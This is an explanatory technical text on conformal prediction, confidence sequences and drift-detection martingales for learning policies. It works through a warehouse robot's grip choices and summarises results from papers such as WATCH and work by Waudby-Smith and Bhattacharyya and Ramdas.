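The robot uses the fast grip on a quarter of glass loads and three quarters of towel loads, so a miss with that grip counts as 1/0.25 = 4 on glass and 1/0.75 = 1.33 on towels. At a threshold of 21 dollars, the fast grip misses on 29% of glass loads, so the average weighted miss for glass is 0.25 × 0.29 × 4 = 0.29, the true rate. The propensity cancels in the same way for any load, so the weighted miss is unbiased. Over both kinds of load it averages 16%, above the 10% target, so the level falls to about 5.4%, which gives a threshold of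 26 dollars.

This correction works even if the policy changes after every job, as long as four conditions hold. The program must fix the set before the policy draws its action. The recorded propensity must be correct. Nothing outside the record may influence both the choice and the damage, and every action must keep some minimum probability in every situation. A safety filter that vetoes fast grips on heavy crates after the draw would make the recorded propensity wrong unless the log includes the filter's effect.

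The weights also make the level jump. At a propensity of 5%, one miss counts as 20 and takes about 200 jobs to offset. At 0.1%, offsetting a miss takes about 10,000 jobs. Qiao and colleagues set the step size in proportion to the square root of the smallest propensity divided by the number of jobs. Even so, with 20,000 jobs and a propensity of 0.1%, a single miss would take the level from 0.1 to −0.12 and leave the bound infinite for about 5,500 jobs.

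### Adding a model of the misses

The doubly robust version reduces the noise by starting from a model's guess of the miss probability:

signal = guess + (miss − guess)/propensity if the robot used the action; otherwise just the guess

Suppose the guessed miss rate for the fast grip on glass is 25% and the true rate is 29%. A job with another grip then contributes 0.25, a fast-grip miss contributes 0.25 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25, and a fast-grip hit contributes 0.25 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.75. The average contribution is still 29%.

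This version is called doubly robust because its bias is the product of the errors in the guess and the propensity, divided by the estimated propensity. If the engineer records a propensity of 0.25 as 0.5, the plain weighted miss averages about 15%, half the true value, while the doubly robust signal averages 27%. The doubly robust version fails when both the guess and the propensity are poor. In one such test, the coverage error was about 31 points.

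### Where weighting helped and where it didn't

In the simulations, each with 20,000 rounds, the worst-action coverage errors were as follows. The last three columns show the results with real data.

| Method | Two actions, shifted means | 20 actions | Wrong propensities | Fashion, women | Fashion, men | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 25.2 | 41.8 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
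| Propensity weighting | 1.7 | 7.4 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Doubly robust | 1.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The fashion results use the Open Bandit data, a log of recommendations from the online shop ZOZOTOWN. Qiao and colleagues estimated click rates from it and then generated the outcomes artificially. The stock test simulated a policy that favoured recent winners among four stocks over 2,500 trading days. In these three tests, the plain method was within 3 percentage points of its target, and weighting either improved it by at most half a point or made it slightly worse. Most of the differences are within the confidence intervals.

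Weighting can also add substantial error where there is little bias to correct. When the researchers gave every item in the men's fashion data the same propensity instead of its true one, the error of propensity weighting rose from 3 to 23 points, while the error of the doubly robust method rose only from 3 to 4.

One test used the prediction sets to choose the actions, as the robot with ten grips does. The policy favoured actions with a low predicted loss and a narrow set. The plain method was off by 29 points when the outcomes of some actions varied more than those of others, while the weighted methods were off by 3 to 4. When the outcomes of all actions varied equally, the plain method was off by less than 1 point, and weighting roughly doubled that error.

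Weighted sets are justifiably wider than the plain method's. In a test with five actions, they were about as wide as those of an ideal method that sees every outcome, while the plain method's sets were 72% as wide. The weighted sets covered 97% of the outcomes the policy observed, against a target of 90%, so they were wider than necessary for the actions it took. Having a correct bound for every grip also doesn't solve the selection problem. In the ten-grip example, each grip's bound has exactly 90% counterfactual coverage, but the lowest bound fails 40% of the time. The owner therefore needs weighted bounds to compare the grips and a bound calibrated on chosen grips to predict the next job's damage.

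### Why the policy has to keep exploring

If the robot stops using a grip, the weighted update lowers that grip's bound without new evidence, which is dangerous. The weighted miss of an unused grip is always zero, so its level rises after every job and its bound falls. With 20,000 jobs and a minimum propensity of 5%, the recommended step size is about 0.0016, and after about 5,700 jobs without a fast grip the level passes 1 and the prediction set is empty. A robot that chooses grips with low bounds could return to the fast grip for that reason alone.

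The plain method that updates a grip's bound only when the robot uses that grip has the opposite weakness. If a grip's bound is too high by chance, the robot never uses that grip again, so the bound stays too high.

The minimum probability, called the exploration floor, determines how fast the bounds improve. Qiao and colleagues prove that the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(number of jobs × floor), and that no method that gives informative thresholds most of the time can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/(number of jobs), the error bound therefore does not improve as jobs accumulate.

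Their test with ten actions shows the cost of a higher floor:

| Floor for each action | Probability used up by the floor | Error, doubly robust | Error, simple weighted quantile | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 23 points | 15 points | 0.04 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 points | 5 points | 0.20 |
| 5% | 50% | 2 points | 2 points | 0.91 |

The simple method takes a weighted quantile of each action's 500 most recent scores and has no adaptive level. It did better than the doubly robust method at the two lower floors and handled long feedback delays better. It seems the better starting point for an owner with reliable propensities and a low floor, although it lacks the guarantee.

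### Setting the floor

An engineer can work out the propensity floor from the number of exploratory uses the bound needs. The variance of a weighted miss is roughly alpha divided by the propensity, so the chance error in the average miss rate is about √(alpha/uses), where "uses" is the number of jobs times the floor. With alpha = 0.1, a chance error of 2 percentage points takes about 250 uses, and 1 point takes about 1,000.

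If the owner wants 2-point accuracy within 5,000 jobs, the floor has to be 250/5,000 = 5%. If a fast grip costs 10 dollars more than a gentle one on average, the exploration costs about 2,500 dollars. Spreading the exploration over 50,000 jobs allows a floor of 0.5%, but the total cost is the same and the owner waits ten times as long. Qiao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the smallest possible loss from exploration grows in inverse proportion to the permitted coverage error.

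The floor also adds risk. With drop rates of 2% for the gentle grip and 30% for the fast one, a 5% floor raises the robot's overall drop rate by up to 1.4 points, and this increase has to fit within the tolerated risk. If the owner would never accept a fast grip on a crate of crystal, the engineer should remove that combination from the list of allowed actions and issue no bound for it.

The theory covers only single decisions. In a job with 50 decisions, a minimum probability for each decision doesn't give a useful minimum for the whole sequence.

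### When a miss hides the outcome

In some applications, the prediction set determines what the program can observe. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of a document search in which the user can point out the right document only if the program returned it. Returning a small set therefore means exploring too little. In the warehouse, this would happen if the insurer reported the exact damage only when it was below the bound. After a miss, the engineer would know that the bound was too low, but not by how much.

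Ge and colleagues prove that their method's total extra loss over the best fixed conformal rule grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average extra loss per round goes to zero. They assume that all cases are independent draws from one distribution, which would not hold if the policy changed the cases it receives. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption. It also mentions a harder version, bandit feedback, in which the program receives the true label only if its single predicted label was correct.

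Adaptive conformal inference with a directly adjusted bound can run on this kind of feedback, since it needs to know only whether the cost exceeded the bound. But a miss moves the bound by the same amount whether the cost was 90 dollars or 24. Methods that recompute a quantile from past costs can't run without the missing values. If the owner can get the exact damage for a random sample of misses, the engineer can weight those by 1 over the sampling rate, as Skalse and colleagues do with the labels they request.

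## Bounding the expected cost while the policy changes

A bound on the next episode's cost applies to one job, while a bound on the expected cost applies to the average over many jobs under the same policy. The owner needs a bound on the average to set a yearly breakage budget, compare two policies, or judge whether an update has made the robot worse. The cost is again 1 for a dropped load and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the robot's drop rate.

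The risk-limiting methods in earlier sections mostly do one calculation per update. An owner who checks the drop rate every morning, and may stop the robot on any of those mornings, needs a bound that stays valid under repeated checking.

### Why ordinary intervals fail under repeated looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true average with 95% probability at one sample size, chosen in advance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens when researchers compare two equally good treatments and repeat a 5% significance test as the data come in:

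| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A 95% interval leaves out the true value exactly when the matching 5% test rejects that value, so an owner who recomputes the interval on 100 mornings has roughly a 37% chance of seeing at least one that is wrong. That chance approaches 100% if the owner keeps recomputing indefinitely. The owner is also most likely to act on a morning when the interval is wrong.

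Clinical researchers correct for repeated testing by using a stricter significance level for each test. With ten planned tests, each must use a level of about 1.06% to keep the overall error at 5%. (According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had already arrived at 1.07%.) But this correction requires fixing the number of tests in advance, which isn't possible for a robot in indefinite use.

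A confidence sequence removes that requirement. It is a series of intervals, one after each job, and with a stated probability all of them contain the true value. The owner can check the result after every job and stop whenever it seems clear.

### Betting against a drop rate

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against each possible drop rate. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 dollar and wants to show that the true rate is below some value m. After each job, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

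1 + bet × (m − loss)

The gambler must choose the bet before the job, but can base it on everything seen so far. If the true rate is m, the term in brackets averages zero, so the expected wealth stays the same. If the true rate is above m, the wealth shrinks on average. The wealth can grow large in the long run only if the true rate is below m.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a guarantee. If a gambler starts a fair game with 1 dollar and can never go into debt, the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1/20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. Stopping can't make a fair game profitable, so the gambler's average wealth is still at most 1 dollar. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20 dollars, the average would be more than 1 dollar.

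With a bet of 0.5 against a rate of 10%, an intact load multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a drop multiplies it by 0.55. Against a rate of 30%, the factors are 1.15 and 0.65.

| Job | Outcome | Wealth against 10% | Wealth against 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intact | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 2 | intact | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| 3 | dropped | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 4 | intact | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 5 | intact | 0.67 | 1.14 |

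After 100 jobs with five drops, the wealth is about 5 for the bet against a rate of 10% and about 68,000 for the bet against 30%. The engineer rules out every rate against which the wealth has reached 20, which here gives an upper bound of 12.7%. An ordinary 95% upper bound for the same data is 10.2%. The engineer's bound is higher because it stays valid no matter when the data are checked.

The bound is valid for any betting rule, but the bet size determines when it is tight. With a bet of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the upper bound after 100 jobs would be 18%. After 1,000 jobs with 50 drops, though, the smaller bet gives 6.9% and the larger one 7.3%. Practical rules therefore start with large bets and reduce them as data accumulate. For a two-sided interval, the gambler splits the starting wealth equally between the two directions.

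*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to thresholds that an engineer keeps recalibrating. Its guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the risks of all the recalibrated prediction sets stay below alpha. This guarantee suits a frozen policy with a growing calibration set better than a policy that changes the data it collects.

### A candidate's drop rate from a learning policy's log

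The owner may also want to know the drop rate of a policy that has never run. Suppose this candidate policy would use the fast grip in 20% of jobs and the gentle grip in the rest. The drop rate is 30% for the fast grip and 2% for the gentle one, so the candidate's true rate is 7.6%, but the owner doesn't know this. The log comes from a policy that used the fast grip in 10% of jobs until an update raised the share to 40%.

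The engineer computes each job's importance weight from the policy that was running at the time. The weight times (1 − loss) then averages to the candidate's share of intact loads, so the gambler can bet on it. To test against a drop rate of 10% with a bet of 0.5, the gambler multiplies the wealth after each job by 1 + 0.5 × (weight × (1 − loss) − 0.9).

| Job | Share of fast grips | Grip and outcome | Weight | Factor | Wealth |
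|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | gentle, intact | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 10% | fast, intact | 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 40% | fast, dropped | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 40% | gentle, intact | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 40% | fast, intact | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The policy can learn from jobs 1 and 2 before it handles job 3, because the game only has to be fair for the next job given everything that has happened. It is fair because the policy's probabilities are fixed before it draws the grip. This calculation needs only the probabilities assigned by the policies that ran, whereas the exact weights for a prediction set also need those from policies that would have run if the episodes had come in another order.

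*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) introduced the betting method for this problem, assuming independent jobs, one fixed logging policy and a known limit on the weights. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to logging policies that learn and to weights without a known limit.

### Noisy weights

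The wealth in job 5 fell even though the load arrived intact, because the job's weight was below average. There are two ways to reduce this noise.

Karampatziakis and colleagues add a second bet, on the weights, which must average 1. If the gambler also bets 0.5 that the weight will be below 1, the weight cancels out for intact loads, and each of them raises the wealth by 5%. A drop with a weight of 2 cuts it by 95%. In 1,000 simulated runs, intervals based on both bets came close to their nominal coverage, while those based on the outcome alone were wider than necessary and covered the true value too often. However, a drop with a weight above 2.1 would leave this gambler in debt, so the engineer has to know the largest possible weight to choose the bets.

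The table uses intact loads rather than drops because the weight times (1 − loss) is never negative, so a large weight can only help the gambler. The worst case is a drop, which loses the gambler the same amount whatever its weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use this fact to avoid setting any limit on the weights. In their example, a trial gives a new treatment to one patient in five, except in a small high-risk group, where only one in 1,000 gets it. Most treated patients therefore have a weight of 5, and a few have a weight of 1,000. An interval that scales with the largest weight would be very wide, but the width of theirs depends on the observed variance.

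The other remedy is a prediction of each outcome, as in the doubly robust signal for coverage. The term for each job becomes

weight × (outcome − prediction) + the candidate's average prediction

where the outcome is 1 for an intact load. With the right propensities, even a poor prediction can't bias the result. In the warehouse, the gain from a good one is modest. For jobs under the policy with 10% fast grips, a model that knows both drop rates exactly lowers the variance from 0.123 to 0.098, because whether a particular load falls is mostly chance.

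In a test on images of handwritten digits, where outcomes were easy to predict, Karampatziakis and colleagues found that using a prediction greatly tightened the lower bound on the reward but somewhat loosened the upper one. Splitting the wealth between a gambler with the prediction and one without it got most of the benefit of both. Waudby-Smith and colleagues cap the prediction so that the term can't fall too far below zero. A looser cap gives tighter intervals in long logs but wider ones in short logs.

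### What has to hold

The loss must be bounded, the propensity of each logged action must be known, and the candidate must be fixed before the jobs used to compute its bound. If the engineer trained the candidate on the first 1,000 jobs, the gambler starts betting at job 1,001. The engineer can also list 20 candidates in advance and require a wealth of 400 instead of 20 for each. All 20 sequences then hold at once, and the engineer may pick among the candidates by any rule. Since the wealth grows exponentially, reaching 400 takes about twice as many jobs as reaching 20.

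*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses such a list to find the best candidate. The method drops a policy as soon as its upper bound on the reward falls below another policy's lower bound, and with high probability it never drops the best one. The number of jobs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best two policies, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of jobs. Molitor assumes that each policy's value stays constant.

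Any reweighting requires the logging policy to choose at random. This excludes upper-confidence-bound rules, a common type of learning algorithm that always takes the action with the best optimistic estimate. Given the past, that action has a probability of 1 and every other action has a probability of 0. Suppose such a rule always chooses the gentle grip, and the candidate would use each grip half the time. Every job then has a weight of 0.5. Even with endless data, the engineer could only conclude from the weighted outcomes that the candidate's drop rate is between 1% and 51%, when it is really 16%. Betting on the weights as well would be worse. Because they average 0.5 instead of 1, the gambler's wealth would grow when betting against the true rate, and the method would exclude that rate. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, is acceptable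 if the engineer can compute that probability.

When nobody recorded the propensities, the engineer can keep a separate confidence sequence for each grip on each kind of load and combine them in the candidate's proportions. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares this design with weighting in general terms. Separate sequences remain valid however the policy allocates its jobs, as long as it makes each allocation before seeing the outcome. But the engineer has to split the permitted error among them, and the policy has to keep trying every combination of grip and load that the candidate uses. Weighting doesn't require splitting the error and can be much more efficient, but large weights can cancel that advantage.

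### When the drop rate changes over time

Both grips may drop more loads in winter, when the boxes are damp. The candidate then has no single drop rate, and the gambler's bound can fail. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues with an abrupt change after 1,000 rounds, the betting interval no longer contained the average value. The gambler's wealth depends on the rate at the time of each bet, so the average rate alone doesn't determine it. An owner can keep the lowest upper bound seen so far if the rate is constant, but if the rate changes, a low bound from a good summer would never rise again.

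Waudby-Smith and colleagues instead bound the average of the candidate's drop rates over all jobs so far. They sum the differences between the observed terms and this average, so the sum depends on the drop rates only through their average. They combine the sum with the observed variance to form a process whose expected value can't grow, so Ville's inequality applies again. If the variance is stable, the width of the bound after T jobs shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of T.

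The theorem allows the drop rates to change in any way. But for the interval to describe what would have happened if the candidate had run all along, Waudby-Smith and colleagues also assume that the environment doesn't respond to the robot's past actions or their outcomes. This assumption fails if, for example, the packers use less padding because the robot has been careful. The interval then still covers the average of the candidate's drop rates on each job, given the padding that the actual policy's history had produced.

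### Bounding the whole distribution of costs

An average can hide rare accidents with high costs, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues also give a band around the candidate's entire cost distribution. The band holds for all costs and sample sizes at once, even if costs have no upper limit. The owner can use it to get an upper bound on the cost that the candidate would exceed in 10% of jobs. The band assumes that the distribution doesn't change over time.

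Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, drop that assumption by estimating the average of the distributions of all jobs so far. Each observed cost splits the range of possible costs at that point. The width of the band at 23 dollars, for example, depends on how many times new costs have split the interval containing 23 dollars. If the costs arrive in random order, this happens only about 18 times in 10,000 jobs. The band then extends about 3 percentage points on either side, and the upper bound on the 90% point in the exponential example is about 27 dollars instead of 23.

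The band can be useless at some points when the sequence of costs is arbitrary. If every new cost lands in the interval around 23 dollars, the number of splits equals the number of jobs and the band there never narrows. Hultberg and colleagues explain that some such failures are unavoidable without further assumptions. They also extend their method to importance-weighted data, again without a limit on the weights.

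### Three different drop rates

An owner who asks for "the robot's drop rate" could mean any of three quantities:

| Target | Question for the owner | Jobs that count |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed candidate's rate | Would this policy be acceptable if it ran? | All jobs since the engineer fixed the candidate, reweighted |
| The average over all policies deployed so far | How many loads has the robot dropped per job while learning? | All jobs, unweighted |
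| The current policy's rate | Is tonight's version safe to keep running? | Jobs under tonight's version, or reweighted jobs that played no part in choosing it |

The average over deployed policies is the easiest to bound. Every weight is 1, so the engineer doesn't need propensities, and the theorem for changing drop rates applies directly. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses a confidence sequence to bound a model's running average risk as the model adapts during deployment, and compares it with a bound on the risk before deployment.

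An average over all past jobs can hide a bad update. Suppose the robot drops 1% of its loads over 10,000 jobs, and an update then raises the rate to 30%. After another 100 jobs, the average is 130 drops in 10,100 jobs, or 1.3%. A confidence sequence around 1.3% would be correct for that average, even though the robot now drops 30% of its loads. The average wouldn't pass 10% until the new version had run for 4,500 jobs and dropped 1,350 loads.

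Averages are just as slow to reflect an improvement. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, one policy had already been better than another at several moments before its average advantage first became positive, after 2,037 rounds.

A gambler who starts afresh with the new version finds the problem quickly. To show that the drop rate is above 10%, the gambler bets on drops, and each job multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × (loss − 0.1), which is 2.8 for a drop and 0.8 for an intact load. At a true rate of 30%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 20 jobs.

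Each version then needs its own sequence, and a 5% error for every version would soon produce false alarms. The engineer can give version number j an error of 5% divided by j × (j + 1), which adds up to at most 5% over any number of versions. The 30th version then has to reach a wealth of 18,600, which takes about 64 jobs at a drop rate of 30%. (Releasing a candidate once its interval clears a bar uses the same arithmetic, and so do the martingales that test for exchangeability.)

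Using only a recent window of jobs is a simpler alternative to starting over. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the risk in such a window that holds at all sample sizes if the jobs are independent and identically distributed. An update in the middle of the window breaks that assumption. The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides the allowed error probability among all possible sample sizes, which makes it loose when drops are rare. After 100 jobs without a drop, it is about 25%, while the betting method with a constant bet of 0.5 gives about 6%.

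If the policy changes after every job, each version has only one job of its own, and as Hultberg and colleagues point out, the distribution of a single step generally can't be estimated. The engineer then has to use data from other versions. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) does this for software agents that modify themselves. It accumulates evidence separately for each policy version. To estimate the value of a new version, it reweights runs from older ones, clipping the weights and dividing them by their sum. Clipping and rescaling reduce the noise but introduce some bias, so the fair-game argument doesn't apply to these estimates as it stands. If the packers have changed their habits since the last update, reweighting older runs fails too, and the engineer can estimate the current version's drop rate only from jobs run under that version.

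## Detecting when the calibration no longer holds

A confidence sequence can show that the robot drops too many loads, but not whether the calibration episodes still resemble its current jobs. A 90% bound can fail in 19% of jobs while the total damage stays within the yearly budget. The engineer can test the calibration directly by checking how unusual each new cost would be among the calibration costs.

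### A p-value for every job

The conformal p-value of a job is roughly the share of calibration costs that are higher than the job's cost. If 4 of the 99 calibration costs are higher, the program picks the p-value at random between 4/100 and 5/100. A small p-value means the job's cost is unusually high, and the 90% bound fails exactly when the p-value is 0.1 or less.

If the costs are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the program also adds each job to the calibration set after computing its p-value, the p-values are independent. The engineer can therefore look for a change by checking whether the p-values behave like independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

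### Betting on the p-values

A conformal test martingale, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, does this check with a gambler like the one who bet against drop rates. Before each job, the gambler chooses a nonnegative function of the p-value that integrates to 1 from 0 to 1. After the job, the program multiplies the gambler's wealth by the function's value at that job's p-value. If the p-values are uniform, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair.

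One such function is 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row multiply the wealth by 1.45^13, or about 125. If the gambler starts with 1 dollar and the alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 100 dollars, then by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the robot runs.

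In a more realistic change, such as the mean cost rising from 10 to 14 dollars, small p-values become more common, but large ones still occur. With the bet 1.5 − p, the gambler's wealth grows by about 3.6% per job and takes about 130 jobs to reach 100. The best possible bet would take about 73 jobs, but choosing it requires knowing the change in advance.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package with a family of sharper bets than 1.5 − p, such as 0.5/√p. With 0.5/√p, the wealth reaches 125 after six p-values of 0.05, while 1.5 − p takes thirteen. But when the calibration still holds, 0.5/√p typically loses about 18% of the wealth per job, compared with about 4% for 1.5 − p.

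### When the policy is supposed to change

For a policy that keeps learning, the plain test can raise an alarm just because the policy has changed, which the owner already knows. If an update raises the share of fast grips from 20% to 60%, the gambler who bets 1.5 − p reaches 100 after about 160 jobs, even though each kind of grip is as safe as before.

A more useful test checks whether the update is the only thing that has changed. The engineer applies an importance weight to each calibration cost, and the p-value becomes the weighted share of costs higher than the new one. Suppose the log has 80 gentle and 20 fast jobs, and the next job uses the fast grip and costs 35 dollars. Three fast jobs and one gentle job in the log cost more. Without weights, the p-value is between 4% and 5%. With weights of 3 for fast jobs and 0.5 for gentle ones, the higher costs have a weight of 9.5 out of a total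 of 103. That total includes the new job's own weight of 3, a random part of which is added to the 9.5. The p-value is then between 9% and 12%, because expensive jobs are more likely under a policy that uses the fast grip more often.

If the weights are right and the outcomes of each grip are distributed as before, the weighted p-values are uniform and the gambler can't expect to gain. If the packers start using less padding, small p-values become more common and the gambler's wealth grows. An alarm means that something other than the recorded update has changed, or that the recorded probabilities are wrong.

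### Adapting to mild shifts and finding the cause

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed this weighted version and built a monitoring system on it. The system watches a predictive model, not a policy. It allows the inputs to shift but assumes that the outcome for a given input behaves as before. It works as follows:

1. The main martingale starts with equal weights, like the plain test.
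2. Another martingale runs on the inputs alone and scores each input by how far it is from its nearest neighbours in the earlier data. When its wealth passes a threshold, the system starts to adapt.
3. A classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones. Its output gives the weights, which the system updates after every observation. From this point on, the calibration set stays fixed.
4. The main martingale continues with the weighted p-values and raises an alarm if its wealth passes the alarm line.

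An infinite prediction set always contains the true value, so a system that only counted misses would never flag one. WATCH therefore assigns the lowest possible p-value to any observation whose prediction set is infinite, and a run of such sets can trigger an alarm.

The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Main martingale | Input martingale | Likely cause | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
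| Quiet | Alarm | A mild shift in the inputs, which the weights correct | More crates of glass, of which the log has plenty |
| Alarm | Alarm | An input shift too extreme to correct | A kind of crate that the log hardly contains |
| Alarm | Quiet | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes | Less padding |

This diagnosis can be misleading when the policy is still learning. If the inputs include the robot's choice of grip, the input martingale will react to any large policy update. If the packers also use less padding that month, both martingales would raise an alarm, and the engineer would blame unfamiliar inputs. It is better to run the input martingale on the loads alone and compute the grip weights from the recorded propensities.

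Recorded propensities also prevent unnecessary alarms caused by poorly estimated weights. In one of Prinster and colleagues' simulations, the weights came from a classifier too simple to separate the old inputs from the new ones, and the system raised an alarm over a shift that a better classifier handled.

They tested the adaptation on three real datasets, covering medical spending, bike rentals and the properties of superconductors. On the medical data, they simulated a shift towards younger and better-educated patients, whose spending is easier to predict, after 500 of 3,000 test cases. Coverage of the plain intervals rose, yet the plain martingale raised an alarm. The weighted version kept coverage near 90%, produced narrower intervals and raised no alarm.

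In an image test, the plain martingale also raised an alarm when just under half of the test images were slightly too bright. The weighted martingale raised one only at the strongest brightness level, with 30% of the images left clean. None of these experiments included a model that learned from its own outcomes, and Prinster and colleagues list monitoring AI agents as future work.

### An assumption added in a correction

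For the game to be fair, each p-value must be uniform whatever the earlier p-values were. Early versions of the WATCH paper claimed this for any data distribution, as long as the weights were exact. A later correction added a condition called bag sufficiency, which means that, given the unordered collection of past observations, the order in which they arrived doesn't affect the distribution of the next one.

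The correction includes a counterexample with three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third repeats the second. If they are equal, the third is another fair flip. With exact weights, each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second p-value is below one half, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A gambler who bets 1.5 − p only in those cases gains 8.3% on average from each bet, although the null hypothesis is true. Over many rounds, the gambler could pass any alarm threshold without a real change.

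Many learning policies violate the condition. A script satisfies it by retraining after every job on the whole log and ignoring the order of the jobs, but not if it gives recent jobs more weight or takes a training step on each day's jobs in turn. Even nightly retraining on the whole log violates it, because by noon the policy depends on which jobs came before midnight. The correction didn't affect the WATCH experiments, where the data are independent and the distribution depends only on the time.

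The engineer can restore the condition by splitting the data, as in reweighting, so that the script never trains on the jobs used for monitoring. The monitor then receives fewer jobs and takes longer to detect a change.

Another gap is that the 1% limit on false alarms no longer holds exactly with a fixed calibration set, because all the p-values then depend on the same old costs. Suppose 99 calibration costs came out 10% too low by chance. A gambler with a well-chosen bet would reach 100 and trigger the alarm after about 800 jobs, although nothing in the warehouse had changed. The alarm would be partly justified, because the 90% bound would fail in about 13% of jobs. Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing a new calibration set for each p-value, or treating the alarm as a test of the calibration set as well. Hennhöfer and colleagues add a similar warning to their own fixed-split example.

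### Two ways to limit false alarms

The alarm line at 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The owner could instead limit how often false alarms occur by setting a minimum average run length, which is the average number of jobs until a false alarm when nothing has changed. With an average run length of 20,000 and 100 jobs a week, the owner should expect a false alarm about every four years.

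A detector with a finite average run length will certainly raise a false alarm at some point, so it cannot also have a 99% chance of never raising one. The average can also mislead, since a detector that alarms immediately half the time and otherwise waits 40,000 jobs has an average run length of about 20,000. The owner should therefore ask for a limit on early alarms too. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proposes detectors with at most an m/20,000 chance of a false alarm within the first m jobs, or at most 26% in the first year at 100 jobs a week.

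Prinster and colleagues compared detection delays under both guarantees. The baselines, from an earlier paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas, bet directly on the miss rate of the prediction sets. In each test, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed after 100 observations. The table gives the average number of observations between the change and the alarm, over 200 runs.

| Data | Weighted martingale, 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Miss-rate test, same guarantee | Weighted martingale, average run length 20,000 | Miss-rate detector, same guarantee |
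|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, the martingale detected changes more than three times as fast as the miss-rate detector. Under the looser one, the miss-rate detector was about as fast as the martingale on the bike data and somewhat slower on the other two datasets, but it took over 80 seconds to run, compared with less than one for the martingale. The plain martingale detected changes as fast as the weighted one, so the weights did not slow detection here. These delays are for changes soon after monitoring starts, the easiest case for a martingale.

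### Why late changes take longer to detect

A gambler who bets on every job loses money while the calibration holds. With the bet 1.5 − p, the gambler typically has around 10⁻²⁰ dollars after 1,000 such jobs. If the mean cost then rises from 10 to 14, the gambler needs about 1,250 more jobs to get back to 1 dollar.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay of a plain conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Dividing the initial wealth among several fixed bets doesn't prevent this. WATCH reduces the loss by moving wealth between bets at several speeds. Part of the wealth is in effect never at risk, so the total never falls below 0.2 dollars.

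Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every job and add up all the gamblers' wealth. The gambler who starts just after the change has no losses to recover. To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the gamblers' starting amounts must add up to at most 1 dollar. The first gambler might get 24 cents and the one who starts at job 1,001 about 0.002 cents. To guarantee only a minimum average run length, each gambler can start with a full dollar, and the alarm line is set to that minimum.

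The next table shows the approximate delay when the mean cost rises from 10 to 14 dollars. It assumes the bet 1.5 − p and a large log of costs from before the change.

| Uneventful jobs before the change | One gambler, alarm at 100 | New gambler at every job, 1 dollar in total, alarm at 100 | New gambler at every job, 1 dollar each, alarm at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 170 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 420 | 270 |
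| 10,000 | 12,600 | 500 | 270 |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove a limit on how fast any detector can be. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one new observation gives for the new distribution over the old one. For the jump from 10 to 14 dollars, D is about 0.064. If the detector must limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the shortest achievable delay grows like ln(T)/D as the time T before the change grows. If it must instead meet a required average run length, the shortest delay grows like the logarithm of that run length divided by D.

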